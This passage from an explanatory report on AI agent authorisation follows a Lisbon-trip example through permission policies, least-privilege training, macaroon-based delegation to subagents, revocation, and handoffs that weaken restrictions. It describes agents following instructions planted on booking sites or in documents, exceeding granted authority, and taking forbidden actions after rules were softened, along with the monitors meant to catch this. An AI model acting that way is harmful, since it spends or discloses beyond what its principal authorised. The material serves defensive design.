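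A policy can fail in both ways at once. If the narrow policy also let the agent edit the calendar, its sufficiency would stay at 67% and its tightness would fall to 80%. Yan and colleagues found that leading models often made both errors, omitting permissions the task required while granting unused or sensitive ones, so telling a model to be stricter or more generous wouldn't fix its policies. More reasoning didn't help either. It made each model more consistent in its usual mistake, either granting too much or leaving out something essential.

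Splitting the job into two steps helped. The model first simulated the task step by step and listed everything it might need. It then audited each entry for whether the task required it and how sensitive it was. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to grant too little access, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

The two fractions have weaknesses. Tightness depends on how finely one divides the permissions. If the table had a separate row for each year of old mail, the broad policy would score lower without allowing anything new. The fraction also treats editing the calendar as no better or worse than sending out passport scans. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, avoid the second problem by scoring an agent's actions from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority,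 including changing data, reading secrets and reaching outside systems. They then subtract what the task requires from each score and set any negative result to zero:

excess = max(authority used − authority required, 0)

An agent can't offset reading a secret it didn't need by changing less data than the task allows. Tu and Tu trained a small model with a penalty for excess authority, measured this way. The best of three training runs cut the share of attempts with excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79% and raised the share that completed the task safely from 64.4% to 98.5%.

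Both approaches measure a policy against what the task needs, which can differ from what the principal meant. Suppose the only hotel left in Lisbon requires full passport scans. The task can't be done without sending them, so a policy that allows it can be both sufficient and tight. The team head might still prefer a hotel further away, or no trip at all.

### When software enforces the wrong policy

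Progent and PAuth use a language model to interpret the request and ordinary code to enforce the result. The code can guarantee that the agent performs only acts in A(P). The *verification problem* is that the code can't guarantee A(P) matches the principal's scope, because the model may have misinterpreted her request.

Suppose the model takes "keep it under €4,000" to cover only flights and hotel, and writes a separate rule that allows luggage. The agent buys four bags, and the trip costs €4,020. Every check passes, the solver confirms that no update widened the policy, and the log shows no violations. In PAuth, each website translates the task for itself, so if the airline's model counted bags towards the limit and the hotel's didn't, the two sites would enforce different budgets. Sharma and colleagues assume an unambiguous task because they consider ambiguity and excessive permissions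 separate problems.

The main results for both systems therefore leave the verification problem largely untested. In AgentDojo, the planted instructions are plainly not what the user wanted, and PAuth's 634 bad calls departed from clear tasks. Studies by El Helou and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues examined how well permissions fit the task and found many more errors.

Models also make mistakes when the rule is clear. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a language model that translated written policies into Rego, a programming language for access rules, in a single step. The model's code was wrong for 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something. Typically it set the default to "not allowed" but included no rule that explicitly prohibited the action. The code ran without errors, so a syntax check would not have caught the mistake.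 In 60% of the policies that depended on who owned an object, the model also left out the ownership condition, which gave access to people who shouldn't have had it.

Testing a policy normally requires something trustworthy to compare it with. According to *Reparo* (2026), a paper on generating access policies for software applications, earlier methods used a written specification, a known correct policy or a policy that a person had reviewed. *Reparo* notes that even the policies developers write for their own applications often contain errors. One can at least reconstruct an application's purpose from its code, but the only authority on what a one-sentence request meant is the person who wrote it.

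### Showing the user a readable scope

The most direct remedy is to show the principal the model's interpretation and let her correct it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes converting instructions into a structured permission language that people can review and audit. Progent can require a person to review the first policy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent restate the task before starting, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

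Asking the user to approve a summary of the policy is more promising than asking them to approve every action, because they make one decision about the whole task, as with Claude Code's plans. But the summary has to describe the policy the software will enforce. If a language model writes it from the team head's request, the summary may read "total cost up to €4,000" even though the rule doesn't count baggage fees. Ordinary code should generate the summary from the rules.

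Even when a summary is accurate, a reader may not notice that a rule is missing. Examples close to the limits would be easier to check than a list of rules. An agent might say, "With these permissions, I could buy four bags and spend €4,020," and the reader would notice the misreading at once.

### Using templates that experts wrote

A company could instead have someone write and test a policy for each common kind of task. A "business trip" template might cap the total including all fees, allow payments only to airlines and hotels, and forbid changes to the calendar. The language model would only choose the template and fill in the destination, dates and amount, so it could make fewer kinds of mistakes. The company could also correct a faulty template once for everyone. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a small set of scope statements covered all 128 operations tasks, which suggests that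 a few templates could cover much routine work.

Some of the material for templates already exists. Agent Skills are packages of written instructions for doing a particular job, often including the tools and files for each step. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used them to train models to grant permissions to helper agents. In a test with a mid-sized Qwen model, the precision of its file permissions rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and that of its tool permissions from 59.9% to 73.3%. It also completed more tasks, up from 45.0% to 56.6%. According to the paper, written procedures are better for this purpose than logs of successful runs because a log includes files the agent opened but didn't need.

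With templates, part of the verification problem becomes checking that the model chose the right one. The model might treat a job interview in Lisbon as a business trip and charge the travel to the company card. Unusual tasks fit no template, and a template broad enough to cover them would allow too much for ordinary ones. El Helou and colleagues' matcher also chose from a fixed list, and it still refused many tools that the tasks needed.

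Templates are safer as outer limits than as complete policies. Progent supports fixed rules that apply to every task, and a policy written for one task can't permit anything those rules forbid. If the company forbids sending passport scans outside its own systems, a task policy based on a misreading of the team head's request still can't allow it.

### Giving the words a formal meaning

The most ambitious remedy is to define a restricted form of English in which every permitted sentence has exactly one meaning. The definition would assign each sentence a set of acts, and the software would allow exactly those acts. Any two correct programs would derive the same policy from a sentence, so nobody would have to trust a model's interpretation of it.

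PAuth does part of this. Its language models translate the task into restricted Python, and every later step is deterministic, but the user never sees the Python. In a complete version, the team head would have to write in the restricted language herself or approve a sentence that the model had written in it.

The definition could also be precise but not match what she meant. If it excluded luggage from "the cost of the trip", the €4,020 trip would comply, and she would have little reason to look up the definition. A fixed meaning also can't adapt to circumstances as implied authority does, so this remedy suits rules about amounts, recipients and dates better than standards such as "a reasonable fare".

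Formal rules are still useful to a principal who never reads them, because software can search them for unwelcome consequences. Before the agent starts, a solver that tracked totals could look for allowed purchases that together cost more than €4,000. If it found flights and bags for €2,220 and a hotel for €1,800, the agent could show her that example and ask whether she meant to allow it.

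## Passing authority on to other agents

An AI agent with a large task often gives parts of it to other agents. The agent that hands out the work is an *orchestrator*, and the agents that receive it are *subagents*. For the Lisbon trip, the team head's travel agent might start one subagent to find flights and another to book the hotel. The team head has never dealt with the hotel subagent, so any authority it has must come through the travel agent.

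### When an agent may appoint another

The American Law Institute's Restatement (section 3.15) defines a subagent as a person an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment. The subagent acts for both the agent and the principal, and owes duties to both. The agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

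A principal can expressly allow an agent to appoint subagents. According to UpCounsel's *Subagents*, a guide for businesses, this authority may also come from trade custom, as in real estate, or from an urgent need. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, by contrast, an agent may delegate its authority only if the power of attorney expressly allows it.

AI agents routinely appoint subagents. In Claude Code, an agent starts one with an ordinary tool call. The legal rule applies to software only by analogy, but it helps separate two cases. A subagent that runs in the same harness, under the same account, is much like the original agent doing the work itself, and someone who chooses a product that works this way has probably accepted it. But if the travel agent passes the booking to another company's agent, it discloses the team's plans to a business that the team head didn't choose. It should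 ask her first, unless she has already allowed this.

### Narrowing authority at each step

A subagent should receive only the part of the orchestrator's authority that its own job needs. Passing on a narrower version of one's authority is called *attenuation*. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, sets four conditions for a parent grant p and a child grant c:

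permissions(c) ⊆ permissions(p)

scope(c) ⊆ scope(p)

budget(c) ≤ remaining budget(p)

end time(c) ≤ end time(p)

Scope here means the resources the permissions apply to. For example, "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". If a subagent needs more access than its parent has, it must get a new grant from someone else who can give it.

If every step in a chain narrows the grant or leaves it unchanged, no subagent can have wider authority than the first agent. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this by induction, assuming that a trusted checkpoint verifies each credential. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding software calculates the narrower grant, so the system doesn't rely on the orchestrator to do it correctly. The subagent gets only the permissions that its parent has and its own role also includes.

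Subagents can jointly overspend a budget even if none has a higher limit than its parent. If the travel agent copied its €4,000 limit to a flight subagent and a hotel subagent, together they could spend €8,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of subagents working at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left. The software must also update the balance in a single indivisible step, so that two subagents can't claim the same money.

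### Macaroons

A *macaroon* is a credential that anyone holding it can narrow but nobody can widen. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed it as a replacement for web cookies, which are easy to steal and often give broad access. The restrictions on a macaroon are its *caveats*, and a chain of signatures protects them:

1. A payment service keeps a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with an identifier and calculates a signature from both. It uses HMAC, a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
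2. The travel agent receives the macaroon and adds a caveat, such as "hotels only". It calculates a new signature from the old signature and the text of the caveat.
3. It gives the hotel subagent the identifier, the caveat and the new signature, and keeps the old signature to itself.
4. When the subagent tries to pay, the service recalculates the whole chain from K. It accepts the payment only if the signatures match and the payment satisfies every caveat.

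With two caveats, the signatures are:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2)

A subagent that holds only s₂ can't compute s₁ from it, so it can't remove the second caveat. It can add a third caveat and pass the result on without contacting the service.

Like the PocketOS token, a macaroon works for anyone who has a copy, as López-Alt (2013) points out in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. A subagent that found the travel agent's own macaroon in a file could use it to avoid the added caveats. The signatures also don't track spending, so to enforce "at most €1,800 in total", the service has to keep a running total of payments across all copies of the macaroon.

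### A hotel subagent with €1,800

Suppose the travel agent has bought the flights for €2,080 and has €1,920 left. It gives the hotel subagent a narrower credential:

| | Travel agent | Hotel subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €4,000 for the trip, of which €1,920 remains | €1,800 |
| Sellers | Airlines and hotels | Hotels in Lisbon |
| Dates of stay | Not fixed | 9 to 12 March |
| Authority ends | Friday at 6 pm | Thursday at 6 pm |

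If the subagent follows a message planted on a booking site and tries to reserve a second week, the payment service refuses the payment. It also refuses payment for a suitable hotel at €1,850, although the travel agent could still afford it. The subagent then has to ask the travel agent for a larger share of the budget.

While the subagent holds the €1,800, the travel agent has only €120, which is too little for the four checked bags, which cost €140 in total. If the hotel costs €1,650, the software should return the unspent €150 to the travel agent. The travel agent would then have €270 and could buy the bags, bringing total spending to €3,870. Without that refund, splitting the budget would prevent a purchase that the team head could afford.

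As with the purse, these limits don't capture the purpose of the trip, so the subagent could spend the full €1,800 on non-refundable rooms an hour from the venue. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tries to cover some of this by including a purpose in each grant, which must fall within the parent's purpose. For example, an agent that may summarise contracts can authorise a helper to format the summary, but not to send the text to an outside address that the original grant didn't include. Software can check that "book a hotel" comes under "book a trip", but it can't tell from those labels that the team wants to walk to the conference.

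### Revoking a grant

If the team head cancels the trip on Wednesday, the travel agent and the hotel subagent should both lose their authority. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, but software can stop a subagent that has received no notice. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the grants it makes, and the system checks the chain from the subagent's credential back to the original grant. It rejects the chain if anyone has revoked any part of it, and it never relies on an earlier check.

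Revoking a subagent's authority works only if the service checks for revocations every time. A subagent working through a disconnected system might continue for a while afterward, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants and online checks for risky actions. Revocation also can't undo a booking that the subagent has already made.

Shared subagents need more care. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent accessible as long as at least one independent chain of authority is valid. If a second manager also uses the hotel subagent, cancelling the Lisbon trip shouldn't interrupt that manager's bookings. But the software must record which grant each booking relies on. Otherwise the subagent could pay for the cancelled trip with the second manager's authority, much as Hardy's compiler used its own permission to write to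 a file the user had named.

### How a task changes as agents restate it

Each agent in a chain usually describes the task to the next in its own words, and some of the principal's meaning can be lost each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by assuming that every handoff loses a share ε of the original intent. After k handoffs, the share lost is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

If ε, the share lost at each handoff, is 3%, the total loss is about 14% after five handoffs and 26% after ten. The 3% is an assumption, and real losses are unlikely to be spread so evenly. For example, a summary might keep everything about the Lisbon hotel except the rule to ask before booking non-refundable rooms.

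Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to such rules. In each of their simulated office tasks, a reviewing model correctly identified a step required before an action could go ahead. A model then wrote a handoff, and another model chose what to do without seeing the full policy. In one example, a summary for a vendor needed a security review before being sent. The handoff mentioned the review but called it a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline, and the last model asked to send the summary.

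When the handoff included the full original restriction, the last model never chose a forbidden action. Compressing the information through several simulated stages weakened or removed the restriction in 97.2% of cases, and the last model chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Handoffs that left the next agent to sort out a missing approval weakened the restriction less often (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8%).

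These rates don't measure how often real systems fail. The researchers chose kinds of handoff that were likely to weaken a restriction, and they told the last model to treat the handoff as authoritative and to proceed despite mere caveats. They also simulated all the stages of the compression in a single model response. But the permissions stayed the same throughout, so the difference between the rates must come from the wording of the handoffs.

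Sun and colleagues tested a repair on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. They added a statement that the action must stop, the missing requirement, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The explicit statement to stop mattered most. In a related test, adding that statement alone also cut forbidden actions to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%.

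Telling the last model to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6% without correcting the handoff. Another agent that relied on that handoff could still make the same mistake.

For the Lisbon hotel, the travel agent could write: "Do not pay for a non-refundable room. Only the team head can approve one. Until she does, reserve a refundable room." This is much safer than "refundable preferred", which the subagent could reasonably weigh against price.

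Information can also get lost when a subagent reports back to the orchestrator. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, describes a subagent that couldn't open a World Bank page because the site barred automated visitors. The subagent didn't report the reason, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed in the same way. A hotel subagent should report why it failed, because "no rooms available" and "no rooms under €1,800" call for different responses.

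### Checking the task at the handoff

A subagent may be unable to tell its orchestrator's ideas from the principal's wishes. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction as the user's message, so the task appears fully authorised. The subagent's permission checker may also lack the context to notice the difference. If the travel agent told a calendar subagent to move the team head's Tuesday meeting, both the subagent and its checker could take this as her own request.

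Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it is still clear that the orchestrator chose the task, and can refuse to pass it on. Before the subagent's results go back, a second check reviews everything it did, because instructions planted in something it read may have misled it. If this check finds a problem, auto mode still delivers the results but adds a warning for the orchestrator. The warning can keep the orchestrator from relying on bad results, but it comes too late to prevent what the subagent has already done.

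Anthropic doesn't give separate error rates for these checks. The first check should be better at catching a task the user never requested than at catching the omission of a condition by the orchestrator. "Book a Lisbon hotel for up to €1,800" is a reasonable part of the team head's request, so the checker might approve it even though the rule about non-refundable rooms is missing. When the subagent later pays for such a room, its own checker would have only the orchestrator's instruction and could approve the payment too.

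### Proposed frameworks for delegation

Researchers have proposed several ways to record who delegated what to whom. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that a few early sources share the idea of narrowing authority at each step and preserving the chain of delegation, but that this is not yet a settled consensus.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* builds on the login standards that many websites already use. The user signs a delegation token that refers to separate tokens identifying the user and the agent. The delegation token should specify when it expires or how to revoke it, and it can include limits on scope and a summary of the agent's goal. A website can then confirm that the agent has the user's permission.

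When one agent uses another, it forwards the user's request with a description of the limits. The second agent replies with its interpretation in a structured form, such as read-only access to two columns of a table, and either the user or the first agent approves it. This could reveal a misunderstanding before any work starts. But if the first agent misread the user, it may approve an interpretation with the same mistake. This approach extends login standards, and according to *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, such extensions don't enforce the narrowing of authority over many steps of delegation.

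*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes tokens based on macaroons, with caveats such as "only this folder" and "only reading". It would also limit which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent competent to use a permission may be a poor judge of who else should have it. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, the system would cancel its tokens along the whole delegation chain.

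The proposed liability rules resemble subagency. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then A holds B responsible for C's failures, and B can claim against C. At set points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. An AI agent could meaningfully accept liability only if the company behind it agreed to pay.

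*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a system that keeps authority in a central graph. Tokens carry relations, such as "this user has delegated to this agent", and the system works out the current permissions from the graph. In the paper's example, Alice delegates to a planning agent for a limited time, such as an hour. The planner gives one subagent access to documents and another permission to change code. If a document contains a planted instruction to publish the code, the subagent reading it can't comply, because it has no access to the code.

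Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent has access to something only if a person has that access, an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects the person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. The theorem doesn't show that a subagent has no more access than its orchestrator. Whoever writes the policy decides which scopes count as narrower.

In a speed test on synthetic data with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations, a typical permission check took less than 7 milliseconds, although the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without the added rules. The test involved no language models, so it didn't measure whether subagents did what the user meant.

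| | What the credential carries | Does the original instruction travel with it? | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* | Links to the user's and agent's identities, limits, expiry or revocation details | Optionally, as a summary; agents can forward the request separately | None; worked examples |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Access to a resource, with caveats that later holders can add to | No | None |
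| Ibrahim and Li | Relations between users, agents and sessions | No | Proofs, and speed on synthetic data |

None of these credentials has to include the principal's exact words. Those words would be easy to add, and a subagent or its checker could then compare the orchestrator's instruction with the original. But, as with PAuth, outsiders would learn the team head's budget.

One compromise is to divide the scope statement into separate parts. Ordinary code could copy the part headed "Decisions I keep" word for word into every handoff and leave out the total budget. The hotel subagent would then receive her rule about non-refundable purchases as she wrote it, no matter how the travel agent described the rest of the job.
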